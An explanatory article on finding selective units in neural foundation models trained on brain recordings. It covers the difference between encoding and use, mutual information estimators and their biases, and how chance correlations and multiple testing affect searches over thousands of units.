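# Finding selective and behaviour-predictive neurons in neural foundation models

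## Neural foundation models and what it means for a unit to be selective

A neural foundation model is a large artificial neural network that is pretrained on recordings of brain activity from many animals or people and then reused for new subjects or tasks. The recordings come from electrodes, which detect the electrical spikes of cells, or from calcium imaging, in which a microscope films a fluorescent signal that brightens as cells fire. The network consists of artificial neurons, here called units. Each unit is one coordinate of the network's internal activity, a single number that changes with the input. Researchers look for selective units, whose activity tracks something they recognise, such as the direction in which stripes move across a screen or the speed at which a mouse runs. Whether the network relies on a selective unit is a separate and harder question.

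Pooling brain recordings is harder than pooling text because two mice have no neurons in common, whereas two English documents share a vocabulary. Electrodes can also pick up different cells in the same animal from one day to the next. *A Unified, Scalable Framework for Neural Population Decoding* (Azabou, Arora and colleagues, 2023) names this lack of a shared vocabulary as a central obstacle. The usual workaround is to train one large network on all the animals and fit a small set of extra parameters for each neuron or recording session. The Transmitter's essay *Why neural foundation models work* attributes the benefit of sharing a network to patterns of activity that spread over many neurons and recur in different animals doing the same thing.

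### From stimulus to activity, and from activity to behaviour

One type of model predicts the activity of recorded neurons from a stimulus. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 mice that were watching videos. Their network takes in the video together with the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size. One module works out from the eye position what reaches the retina, and another condenses running and pupil size into a description of the animal's state. The core, which holds most of the network's capacity, combines the two into 512 features at each location in the image. A readout then turns those features into a predicted response for each recorded neuron. For neuron n at time t the prediction is

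rₙ(t) = exp(hₙ(t) · wₙ + bₙ)

where hₙ(t) is the list of 512 features at the location to which that neuron responds, wₙ is the neuron's own list of 512 weights, and bₙ is a constant.

Wang and colleagues trained the core on data from eight mice, covering more than 900 minutes of video and about 66,000 neurons, and then froze it. For a new mouse, they fitted only the other modules. Less than 30 minutes of training data from that mouse brought the median noise-corrected correlation between predicted and recorded responses above 0.65. Networks trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour of data to do the same.

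The other type runs in the opposite direction, from recorded activity to behaviour or to the stimulus. POYO, built by Azabou, Arora and colleagues, represents each spike separately, using its time and a learned vector for the neuron that fired it. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, compresses the sequence of spikes into a smaller set of internal vectors. The model then queries these vectors to predict, say, hand velocity at a given moment in a given session. The training data covered 158 sessions from seven monkeys. To move POYO to a new recording, the researchers freeze the network and learn only the vectors for the new neurons and the new session.

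*Multi-Session, Multi-Task Neural Decoding from Distinct Cell-Types and Brain Regions* (Azabou, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces POYO+, which extends the design to calcium imaging from 256 mice and to 12 decoding tasks at once. If a mouse watches a drifting grating (a pattern of stripes that moves in one of eight directions) for one second, the network outputs 30 values of running speed, 30 of pupil position, one orientation and one temporal frequency from the recorded activity.

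Some models use neural activity as both input and output. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a network called NEDS on neural activity and behaviour together, with part of the input hidden. The network predicts behaviour from activity when the behaviour is hidden, and activity from behaviour when the activity is hidden. (The paper calls the second operation "encoding", a different use of the word from the one below.) An earlier model, in *Towards a “universal translator” for neural dynamics at single-cell, single-spike resolution* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues), learned to reconstruct hidden neural activity alone, so its inputs and outputs were both recorded neurons.

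None of this work has yet produced a general-purpose model of the mouse brain. In *BrainWideBench*, Andre, Mahato and colleagues (2026) pretrained several models on data from 126 mice and tested them on 13 others, measuring how well they decoded behaviour, predicted neural activity and identified a neuron's brain region. Pretraining helped, but no method did well on all three tests, and the gains depended strongly on how closely the training objective matched the test. The selectivity of units in such a network probably also depends on what researchers trained the network to predict.

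### Three things called "neurons"

In the literature, "neuron" can mean a recorded cell, a hidden unit or an output unit, so a claim to have found a selective neuron means something different in each case.

A recorded neuron is a biological cell whose activity is in the data. In POYO and POYO+, this activity is the input. Searching for selectivity among recorded neurons is ordinary neurophysiology and doesn't require a network, because one can compare each cell's firing directly with the stimulus or the behaviour. Azabou, Arora and colleagues call their recorded cells "units" because some recording channels mix spikes from several cells. Below, "unit" always means part of a network.

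A hidden unit lies between a network's input and output and is not designed to correspond to any particular cell, so a search among hidden units examines what the network has learned to represent. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) searched the hidden units of eight networks that predict activity in the primary visual cortex of mice. They presented gratings to each frozen network and measured each unit's response, much as a physiologist would with a cell. Networks that predicted the recorded activity about equally well could still differ substantially in the tuning of their hidden units, so a good fit to brain data does not determine what the hidden units do. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) similarly examined the model of Wang and colleagues, and distinguished the features inside its readout,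 which are hidden units, from its final outputs.

In a model that predicts neural activity, each output unit stands for one recorded neuron, so the unit's selectivity is a prediction about that neuron that experimenters can check. Wang and colleagues showed the same moving noise patterns to mice and to the network, then compared the orientation that most strongly drove each neuron with the one that most strongly drove its output unit. Among the 11% of neurons whose output units were most selective, the median difference was 4 degrees. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses models of this kind, often called digital twins, to describe in words what neurons in the monkey visual cortex are selective for. Results like these are evidence about the brain and about the model's accuracy. They don't show how the network arrives at its predictions, which is a question about its hidden units.

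### Tuning and selectivity

Tuning is the way a unit's average activity changes with the value of a variable. Take a unit whose activity averages 6 when stripes drift left or right and 2 when they drift up or down. Those four averages are its tuning curve. Selectivity reduces the curve to a single measure of how strongly the unit favours some values over others. For orientation, Wang and colleagues use the index

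OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

where r(θ) is the mean response to motion in direction θ, and the sums run over all the directions shown. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to a single orientation. For the unit above, the factor e^(2iθ) equals +1 for left and right and −1 for up and down. The numerator is therefore 6 + 6 − 2 − 2 = 8, the denominator is 16, and the index is 0.5. A companion index for direction replaces 2iθ with iθ. Leftward and rightward responses then cancel, as do upward and downward ones, and the same unit scores 0. It is moderately selective for orientation and not at all for direction, and a search for direction alone would pass over it.

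In a broader sense, a unit is also selective if it responds more to one variable than to others. An example is a unit whose activity varies with running speed but not with the stripes.

### Reading, removing and sharing information

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a variable from a network's internal activity. Lima and colleagues trained one to tell which of eight orientations a grating had. It was right 78% of the time in one of their networks and 41% in another, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

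Ablation fixes a unit's activity at zero or at its mean and measures the change in the output. For example, *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) set selected internal units in an extended version of POYO+ to zero and measured how well the model still decoded the grating.

Redundancy means that several units carry the same information, so the network can do without any one of them. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an example from the mouse brain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When experimenters briefly silenced the motor planning area in one hemisphere, the activity that precedes a movement soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the end of the delay.

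Synergy means that units together carry information that none of them carries alone. For example, if two units are each on half the time, and a mouse turns left when they agree and right when they differ, then either unit alone is useless for predicting the turn.

In superposition, a network represents more features than it has units, so single units mix several features. Two units can represent running speed, pupil size and contrast as three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, but each unit then responds to at least two of the three.

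These last three conditions make search results harder to interpret. Redundancy can make an informative unit look dispensable, any method that examines units one at a time misses synergistic information, and superposition makes each unit's tuning less distinct.

### Encoded and used

A variable is encoded if one can read it from the model's internal activity. A variable or a unit is used if changing it inside the model changes the model's output. Tuning curves and probes give evidence of encoding, but only an intervention or exact knowledge of the network's arithmetic gives direct evidence of use.

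*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) gives a more formal account that separates encoding from decodability. It defines internal activity as encoding a variable M if the mutual information between them (the average reduction in uncertainty about M once the activity is known) exceeds a small threshold. M is decodable if a readout from a chosen family can recover it with an error below a chosen tolerance. Activity can carry enough information about M to encode it but too little to make it decodable. A linear probe can also fail where a nonlinear one succeeds, so decodability depends on the probe as well as on the network. The network uses M only if intervening on M changes the output. M can be decodable without being used, for example if a probe recovers M from the activity but the output depends only on another variable, Z, which changes in M do not affect.

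In the readout formula of Wang and colleagues, setting a single feature h to zero multiplies the predicted response of a neuron with weight w on that feature by exp(−hw). Suppose the feature follows running speed perfectly and currently has the value 2. Removing it cuts the prediction for a neuron with a weight of 0.5 to 37% of what it was, but leaves the prediction for a neuron with a weight of 0.01 at 98%, even though the feature's tuning is identical in the two cases. How much a model uses a feature therefore depends on the output, and a running-speed unit in a model with many outputs may matter a great deal to one of them and hardly at all to another. There is no formula this simple for units deeper in the network, so researchers have to experiment.

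It is not well known how often models of brain data encode information that they do not use, but there is ample evidence that other networks do this. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), a study of language models, found in controlled synthetic tests that a probe can extract a property with high accuracy even when the task does not require it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials that a language model got wrong in one condition, 37 times the chance rate.

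A poor probe result also doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the activity being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects, and replaced parts of their internal activity with activity from other images. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from it. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activity at those positions, but replacing it no longer affected the answer.

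A probe can succeed even when the model doesn't use the variable being probed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the main ways this can happen. The probe may pick up a correlate of the variable, such as word frequency instead of part of speech. Later layers may never use what the probe reads. A flexible enough probe may fit noise. To test whether a language model uses a property, *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing it from the internal activity and measuring what happens to the main task. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises the result as showing that probe accuracy need not correlate with importance for the task.

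Hu and colleagues cite work on human vision that found a similar gap. Experimenters could decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised it.

### Three views of a selective unit

Researchers draw different conclusions from these findings. One view is that single units carry meaning. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) supports this view with units in a model of tabular data that are moderately but significantly selective for high-level concepts. Another view is that selectivity is a poor guide to importance. Hu and colleagues point to image networks in which a unit's selectivity predicted little about how much the task depended on it. A third view is that the right units to study are combinations of neurons. Hu and colleagues also note that task variables in the prefrontal cortex can still be read from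 the population even after researchers exclude the individually selective cells.

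## Mutual information as a measure of tuning

To interpret selective units, researchers first need a score for how closely each unit tracks a variable. Many use mutual information, which detects forms of tuning that correlation misses and puts very different variables on one scale. However, it is hard to estimate from limited data and can rank units differently from other common measures of selectivity.

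### Entropy and mutual information

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If a variable S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy in bits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Eight equally frequent grating directions have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. A variable that never changes has an entropy of 0. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016) give the example of a fair die in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*. Its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Learning that the roll was even leaves three equally likely outcomes, which reduces the entropy to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and so provides exactly 1 bit of information.

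Mutual information applies the same subtraction to a unit's activity X and a variable S:

I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X) = H(X) − H(X|S)

Here H(S|X) is the average entropy that remains in S once X is known. The two expressions are equal, so the activity is as informative about the variable as the variable is about the activity. Mutual information is 0 only if the two are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of either one. A unit can therefore carry at most 3 bits about eight directions, and a unit that is only on or off can carry at most 1 bit about anything.

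### Advantages over correlation

Correlation measures how well a straight line describes a relationship, but tuning is often nonlinear. Suppose a mouse moves at slow, medium and fast speeds equally often, and a unit is active only at medium speed. The correlation between the unit's activity and speed is zero, but their mutual information is 0.92 bits, the maximum for an on-off unit that is active a third of the time.

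Circular variables cause a different problem for correlation. Directions of 1 and 359 degrees are almost the same but numerically far apart, so a neuron's correlation with direction depends on where the scale starts. Choices between left and right have no numerical scale. Mutual information depends only on the probability of each combination of neural response and variable value, so it applies to all these cases and is always measured in bits.

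When two variables jointly follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, their correlation r fixes their mutual information:

I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

A correlation of 0.23 corresponds to 0.04 bits, 0.45 to 0.16 bits and 0.9 to 1.20 bits, so halving a strong correlation removes most of the information. Mutual information measures the strength of a relationship but not its sign, so the formula gives the same result for r and −r, and a unit that becomes inactive when the mouse runs can score as highly as one that becomes active.

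### Three measures that disagree

Suppose an animal runs in 500 of 1,000 time windows, and unit A is on in 400 of the running windows and 100 of the still ones. Without observing the unit, the entropy of whether the animal is running is 1 bit. The probability of running is 80% when the unit is on and 20% when it is off. The remaining entropy is 0.722 bits in both cases, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

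Unit B is on in 50 running windows and off in all others. When it is on, the animal is certainly running, so the remaining entropy is zero. When it is off, which happens in 450 running and 500 still windows, the remaining entropy is 0.998 bits. The average remaining entropy is therefore 0.95 × 0.998 = 0.948 bits. Subtracting this from the initial 1 bit gives a mutual information of only 0.052 bits.

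A popular alternative is the selectivity index that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience to study image networks:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's mean activity for the class that drives it most, and μ_rest is its mean activity across all other classes. Unit A has means of 0.8 and 0.2, which gives 0.6. Unit B has means of 0.1 and 0, which gives 1.0, the highest possible value. The index therefore puts B first and mutual information puts A first.

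Both rankings are reasonable, but they measure different things. The index measures how exclusively a unit responds to one behaviour, and unit B responds only during running. Mutual information measures how much one learns about the behaviour from a typical window, and unit B is silent during 90% of the running. Guessing "running" whenever a unit is on and "still" whenever it is off would be right 80% of the time with unit A and 55% with unit B.

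Morcos and colleagues saw the same divergence in real networks. In a network that classified small photographs, batch normalisation, which rescales units' activity during training, lowered the units' selectivity index but raised their mutual information with the class. The researchers suggest that batch normalisation encourages units to carry some information about several classes, which lowers the index.

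The index also depends on which level of a unit's activity counts as zero. Adding 1 to unit B's activity changes its means to 1.1 and 1, and its index falls from 1.0 to about 0.05. The unit's mutual information stays the same, because relabelling "off" and "on" as 1 and 2 doesn't change any probabilities. The index suits units whose activity is never below zero, because it can exceed 1 when activity can be negative, as in many layers of a transformer.

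A third measure comes from Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. For each class s, they compare the distribution of the unit's activity within that class with its distribution overall. The difference between the two is the specific information of the class:

D(s) = Σ p(x|s) log₂ [p(x|s) / p(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible activity values x. This is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Kullback-Leibler selectivity is the largest D(s) over all classes. Mutual information is the average of D(s), weighted by how often each class occurs, so it can never be larger.

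For unit A, running and stillness both have a specific information of 0.278 bits, so its Kullback-Leibler selectivity is also 0.278 bits. Amjad and colleagues state that the two measures are equal only when both are zero, but unit A is a counterexample. For unit B, the specific information is 0.030 bits for running and 0.074 bits for stillness, so its selectivity is 0.074 bits. Stillness determines this value even though the unit is never on during stillness.

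The measures differ more when there are more classes. Suppose unit C is on for one of eight equally frequent directions and off for the rest, and unit D is on for four of the eight.

| Unit | Mutual information (bits) | Selectivity index | Kullback-Leibler selectivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: on in 80% of running and 20% of still windows | 0.278 | 0.6 | 0.278 |
| B: on in 10% of running windows only | 0.052 | 1.0 | 0.074 |
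| C: on for one direction of eight | 0.544 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| D: on for four directions of eight | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Mutual information ranks unit D, which splits the directions evenly, above unit C. The other two measures favour unit C, which is closer to what most people mean by a selective unit. However, Kullback-Leibler selectivity can be high because of only a few examples. A class that makes up a fraction p of the data can have a specific information of up to log₂(1/p) bits, so a behaviour that occurs in 10 of 1,000 windows can produce a score of 6.6 bits.

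### Estimating mutual information with bins

The example gave the probabilities, but in practice researchers have to estimate them from a limited number of trials. A unit's activity is also usually a continuous number that never takes exactly the same value twice.

The simplest solution is to divide the activity into bins. One counts the trials in each combination of activity bin and stimulus value, divides the counts by the total number of trials to estimate probabilities, and puts these into the definition of mutual information. The bins can have equal widths or contain equal numbers of trials. Ince and colleagues prefer equal numbers for roughly bell-shaped data, because equal widths leave the outermost bins almost empty.

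The result depends on the number of bins. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested binning on simulated data for which he knew the true answer. The estimate was too high with few data points in each bin and too low with many. If every point has its own bin, the bin identifies the trial and therefore the stimulus, so any unit appears to carry the full 3 bits about eight directions, whereas if all the points share one bin, every unit appears to carry no information. An intermediate bin size was accurate, but it was about 100 points per bin for one simulated distribution and about 600 for another, although both data sets contained 10,000 points. One therefore can't choose the right size without already knowing the shape of the distribution.

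Coarse bins are sometimes good enough for ranking units. Amjad and colleagues used only two, roughly "off" and "on", and found that finer bins had little effect on how units ranked within a layer. With two bins, however, a unit that is always on but more active for some directions than others would look uninformative.

### Upward bias from limited data

Binned estimates are too high on average, even with a sensible number of bins. An untuned unit will by chance be slightly more active in trials for some directions than for others, and the calculation counts these differences as information. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that mutual information can't be negative. Since an untuned unit's true value is zero, its estimates can only err upwards, and the errors don't cancel out across repeated experiments.

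The size of the bias is predictable. Let R be the number of activity bins, C the number of values of the variable and N the number of independent trials. For an untuned unit, the binned estimate multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (R − 1)(C − 1) degrees of freedom. The mean of a chi-square distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so

bias ≈ (R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2)

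With 20 activity bins, 8 directions and 1,000 trials, the bias is 19 × 7 / 1,386, or about 0.096 bits. A unit with no tuning would appear to carry almost twice as much information as unit B, which responds only to running. The bias hardly affects unit B's score, because with two activity values and two behaviours it is only 0.0007 bits.

If a ranking uses the same variable and the same bins throughout, the bias is about the same for every unit and barely changes the order. The bias matters much more in comparisons between variables. With 20 activity bins and 1,000 trials, it is 0.096 bits for eight directions but only 0.014 bits for running versus stillness. Without a correction, untuned units will look weakly tuned to direction.

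One correction subtracts the bias that the formula predicts. The formula assumes that every bin contains data, but *Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex* notes that the bias depends on how many bins do, and adjusts for this. Another correction shuffles the stimulus labels, recomputes the mutual information and subtracts the result. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* uses 100 shuffles. Shuffling slightly underestimates high values but works better for low ones, where the bias matters most.

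Corrections fail if there is too little data. According to *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, the crucial quantity is the ratio of trials per stimulus to possible responses. Five on-off neurons have 32 joint responses and ten have 1,024, so the data needed to measure a group's joint information grow very quickly with its size. This is one practical reason searches score units one at a time, even though some are informative only in combination.

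Mutual information estimates need extra care when units are rarely active. *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* simulated place cells, which fire at particular locations, along paths that real mice had taken. Uncorrected estimates of the cells' information about location were too high, especially for shorter recordings and cells that fired less.

Ince and colleagues point out that correcting for bias makes mutual information estimates more variable, which can reduce the power of a test for whether a unit is tuned at all. Such a test can instead compare the uncorrected score with scores from shuffled data, which have the same bias.

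### Nearest-neighbour estimators

Estimating mutual information from the distances between data points avoids bins. Points are closer together where probability is higher, so *The topology of synergy* describes the distance from a point to its kth nearest neighbour as a guide to the local probability.

The standard method for two continuous variables, such as a unit's activity and running speed, comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*. Each time window is a point on a plane, with activity on one axis and speed on the other. For each point:

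1. Find its kth nearest neighbour on the plane, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in activity and in speed.
2. Count the points that are closer than this in activity, whatever their speed. Call this number n_x.
3. Count the points that are closer than this in speed, whatever their activity. Call this number n_s.

The estimate, in natural units that one divides by ln 2 to get bits, is

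I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_s + 1)⟩

where the angle brackets denote an average over all points, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Ignoring the difference between ψ and the logarithm makes the idea clearer. If activity and speed are independent, the share of points that are close in both should equal the share that are close in activity times the share that are close in speed. In symbols, k/N ≈ (n_x/N)(n_s/N), and the terms of the estimate then cancel to zero. With 1,000 windows and k = 4, independence implies that n_x and n_s are around 63 each. If they are only around 20 each, the mutual information is roughly log₂(4 × 1,000 / 400), or 3.3 bits.

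One could also use neighbour distances to estimate the entropies of activity, speed and the pair separately, and combine them. *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions* (2023) explains that this works less well because each entropy estimate has its own bias, and the biases are unlikely to cancel. Kraskov's method reduces this problem by using the same distance for a point's neighbours on the plane and along each axis.

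Kraskov and colleagues found that estimates for independent variables averaged zero, within statistical error, for every distribution they tried, though they had no proof that this always holds. An average of zero is a great advantage over binning, because most units in a search are probably untuned for most variables. Individual estimates still vary around zero. A small k makes them vary more, while a large k blurs fine detail. Kraskov and colleagues recommend a k of 2 to 4 for most purposes.

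The method can fail in at least two ways. Tied values break the neighbour counts, and ties are common in networks because many units output exactly zero whenever their input is negative. The usual remedy is to add a little random noise. Very skewed data can also produce wrong answers. Kraskov and colleagues found that the method failed on one strongly skewed distribution but gave excellent results once they took logarithms of the data.

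Ross adapted the method to a continuous activity and a discrete variable such as direction. For each trial, one finds the kth nearest neighbour in activity among the trials with the same direction, then counts how many trials of any direction lie within that distance. Call this count m. If N_s is the number of trials with that direction, the trial contributes

ψ(N) − ψ(N_s) + ψ(k) − ψ(m)

and the estimate is the average over all trials. Suppose there are 1,000 trials, 125 for each of eight directions, and k = 3. For an untuned unit, trials of all directions are mixed together, so m is around 24 and the contribution is about zero. For a unit whose activity separates the directions completely, m is 3 and the contribution is about 3 bits. In Ross's simulations this was much more accurate than binning, except where the bin size happened to be a lucky choice.

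### The Gaussian copula

The nearest-neighbour methods are slow if one has to repeat them for thousands of units and thousands of shuffles. Ince and colleagues proposed a faster estimator. It relies on the fact that mutual information does not change if one stretches or squeezes either variable's scale, as long as the order of the values stays the same. For two continuous variables it works as follows:

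1. Replace each value of a variable by its rank among the N values, and divide by N + 1.
2. Convert these numbers into the corresponding values of a standard bell curve, so that the variable has a Gaussian distribution whatever it looked like before.
3. Do the same for the other variable and compute the correlation r between the two.
4. Put r into the Gaussian formula, −½ log₂(1 − r²).

The name comes from the copula, the part of a joint distribution that describes how two variables depend on each other, separately from their individual distributions. For a discrete variable, one transforms only the activity, then subtracts its average Gaussian entropy within each class from its overall Gaussian entropy.

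The estimator assumes that the dependence between the transformed variables is Gaussian. If it isn't, the formula gives a lower bound on the true mutual information, because a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy of any with the same correlations. A wrong assumption can therefore hide a unit's tuning, but only sampling error can make an untuned unit look tuned. Using ranks also makes the method robust to outliers.

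The basic version of this estimator loses much of mutual information's advantage. It assigns almost no information to a unit that is active only at medium speed, because the unit's correlation with speed is near zero after the transformation, just as it was before. *INTENSE* (Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each behaviour with several numbers. Speed x becomes the pair x and (x − c)², where c is a typical speed, and the squared term detects units that prefer medium speeds. A direction θ becomes cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The terms in 2θ, like the one in the orientation index, detect units that respond equally to opposite directions. The estimator can still miss tuning with more peaks. For example, a unit that responds equally to left, right, up and down, but not to the diagonals, would score about zero.

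Pospelov and colleagues applied their method to neurons recorded in the hippocampus of 16 mice and compared it with ordinary correlation, using the same statistical test for both. Correlation detected 54% of the relationships that mutual information had found, and only 30% of those with head or body direction. Mutual information detected 82% of an equal number of the strongest relationships that correlation had found. When the researchers gave correlation the same expanded descriptions of behaviour, it detected 75% of the relationships that mutual information had found. A good part of mutual information's advantage therefore came from these descriptions, and a regression using the same descriptions would have captured that part too.

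*Parametric Copula-GP model for analyzing multidimensional neuronal and behavioral relationships* uses more flexible copulas. It lets the form of the dependence change with another variable, such as the animal's position, and combines calcium signals with behavioural measurements recorded on different scales. For a first pass over many units, the main choice is between the Gaussian copula, which is faster, and nearest neighbours, which is more general. Running both on the highest-scoring units and a random sample of the others would show how much the choice matters.

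### Normalised scores

Mutual information can be higher when the variables have more entropy, so some researchers divide it by an entropy to get a score between 0 and 1. The score can depend on which entropy they use. Unit B carries 0.052 bits of information about running, which is 5% of running's 1 bit of entropy. But B is so rarely on that its own entropy is only 0.286 bits, and 0.052 is 18% of that. Unit A scores 28% either way, so dividing by the unit's entropy instead of running's shrinks A's lead over B from more than fivefold to about one and a half times. Normalising doesn't remove the bias from limited data either.

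*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), a tool for exploring units in a model of tabular data, defines a unit's "saliency" for a concept as the normalised mutual information between the two. It defines selectivity as that saliency divided by the sum of the unit's saliencies for all the concepts under study. This ratio separates units that specialise in one concept from units that carry some information about all of them, which mutual information with a single variable can't do.

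The score depends on the list of concepts, however. A unit with a saliency of 0.2 for running and 0.1 for pupil size has a selectivity for running of 0.67. If the researcher adds three more variables, each with a saliency of 0.1, the selectivity falls to 0.33, although the unit has not changed. In medical data, Knauer and colleagues found higher selectivity for 24 broad diagnostic categories than for several hundred narrower ones, a gap they attribute to the normalisation. Such scores are comparable only between studies that use the same list.

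### Limits of a score in bits

Mutual information depends on both the unit's tuning and how often each value of the variable occurs. If the animal in the example ran in 10% of the windows instead of half, and unit A still came on in 80% of running and 20% of still windows, its score would drop from 0.278 to 0.105 bits, but its selectivity index would remain 0.6. A difference in score between two animals may therefore reflect only how much each one ran.

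A unit can also have a high score when its activity barely changes with the stimulus. A frozen network normally gives the same activity every time it receives the same input. Suppose a researcher shows it one grating in each of eight directions, and a unit's activity rises in steps of 0.001 from 0.501 for the first direction to 0.508 for the last. Each value identifies one direction, so the mutual information is 3 bits, the maximum for eight equally frequent directions. Bins coarse enough to group all eight values together would give a score of zero. Varying the gratings' contrast and position makes the test more meaningful, because the unit's activity then has to distinguish directions despite other changes in the input.

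Comparing scores across layers is risky too, and Amjad and colleagues advise against it. In most of the image networks they studied, single units in deeper layers carried more information about the class than those in earlier layers. In a simple layered network, a whole layer can't contain more of this information than the layer before it, because processing can't create information. Early layers spread the information across many units, while individual units in later layers carry more of it and often duplicate one another. A ranking of the whole network would therefore select mostly late units.

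We also cannot tell from a score alone which variable a unit responds to when several vary together. A unit that follows pupil size will also carry information about running, because a mouse's pupils widen when it runs.

The most important limit is that a score in bits is evidence that a unit encodes a variable, but not that the network uses that information. An exact copy of unit A with all its outgoing weights set to zero would still carry 0.278 bits about running, but it would have no effect on the network's output.

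## Searching thousands of units: chance, time lags and correlated variables

A search scores every combination of unit and variable, and the highest score looks impressive even if no unit is tuned to anything. Ten thousand units and 20 variables make 200,000 pairs, of which about 200 would pass a test at p < 0.001 by chance. Much of the work in a search is therefore estimating the scores chance would produce. This is difficult with brain data because neural activity and behaviour both change slowly.

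### The steps of a search

Searches differ in detail, but a careful one goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose the variables before looking at any scores.
2. Freeze the network, run it on recordings from outside its training data, and save every unit's activity in each time window.
3. Score every unit-variable pair, with mutual information or another measure.
4. Break the link between activity and variable, for example by shuffling, and score the pairs again. Many repetitions give a null distribution, which is the range of scores to expect by chance.
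5. Correct for the number of tests.
6. Rank the pairs that pass.

Held-out recordings matter because a network can memorise its training data, and a unit that follows running speed in a memorised session may not follow it in a new one. Researchers also need fresh data to check the ranking, because the top unit's score is partly due to chance and will usually fall when they measure it again on data they didn't use to choose it.

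The simplest correction for many tests is Bonferroni's, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 200,000 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00000025. The smallest p-value that n shuffles can give is 1/(n + 1), so each pair would need about four million shuffles. For a max-statistic correction, a thousand shuffles are enough. After each shuffle, researchers record only the highest score among all the pairs, and a real score passes if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This method also accounts for units that duplicate one another. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false pairs among those that pass, which suits an exploratory search whose results researchers will test again.

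### Nonsense correlations

Two slowly drifting time series often appear related even when they are not. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recounts a satirical demonstration in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency. It also gives a more realistic example from a decision task in which stimuli are more likely to appear on one side for about 100 trials, and then on the other. If the electrode drifts away from a cell after the first 100 trials, the cell seems to fall silent just as the more likely side changes, so it will appear tuned to the more likely side in a standard test.

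Standard tests make this mistake because they treat every time point as independent evidence. Take two unrelated signals whose memory of their own past fades exponentially, and let a and b be the correlations between neighbouring samples in each. For estimating the correlation between the signals, N samples are worth only about

N (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. A ten-minute recording at 20 frames per second has 12,000 samples. If a and b are both 0.99, which means that each signal's memory fades over about five seconds, those samples are worth about 120 independent ones. The typical size of a chance correlation is then 0.09 instead of 0.009.

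Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten cells with slowly drifting firing rates over 200 trials, along with behaviour that had no connection to them. The behaviour either switched between two states in blocks of trials or drifted continuously. He then counted how often different methods reported a relationship:

| Method | False positives, block behaviour | False positives, continuous behaviour |
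|---|---|---|
| Standard regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, holding out random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, holding out runs of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Predicting later trials from earlier ones only | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift (explained below) | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Cross-validation does not rule out spurious correlations caused by slow drifts. The drifts extend from the training trials into the test trials, so a probe can do well on held-out parts of a session even when activity and behaviour are unrelated. Harris argues that two time series are related only if the relationship holds across repeats of the experiment, not just across time points within one session.

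### Shifting instead of shuffling

Shuffling the time points gives a poor null distribution because it destroys the slow drifts that cause large chance correlations. In the ten-minute example, chance correlations after shuffling would be around 0.009, so an ordinary chance correlation of 0.09 would look like a ten-sigma discovery. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, compared four kinds of null distribution on scalp recordings from 121 people listening to a story. Shuffling gave by far the narrowest distribution and therefore the most false positives. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) documents the same failure when sample-by-sample shuffling is applied to a measure that detects nonlinear relationships.

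Shifting one series in time relative to the other gives a better null distribution. Each series keeps its own slow drifts, but the two no longer line up. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) explains, for pairs of neurons, that chance matches are just as likely in the shifted data as in the original.

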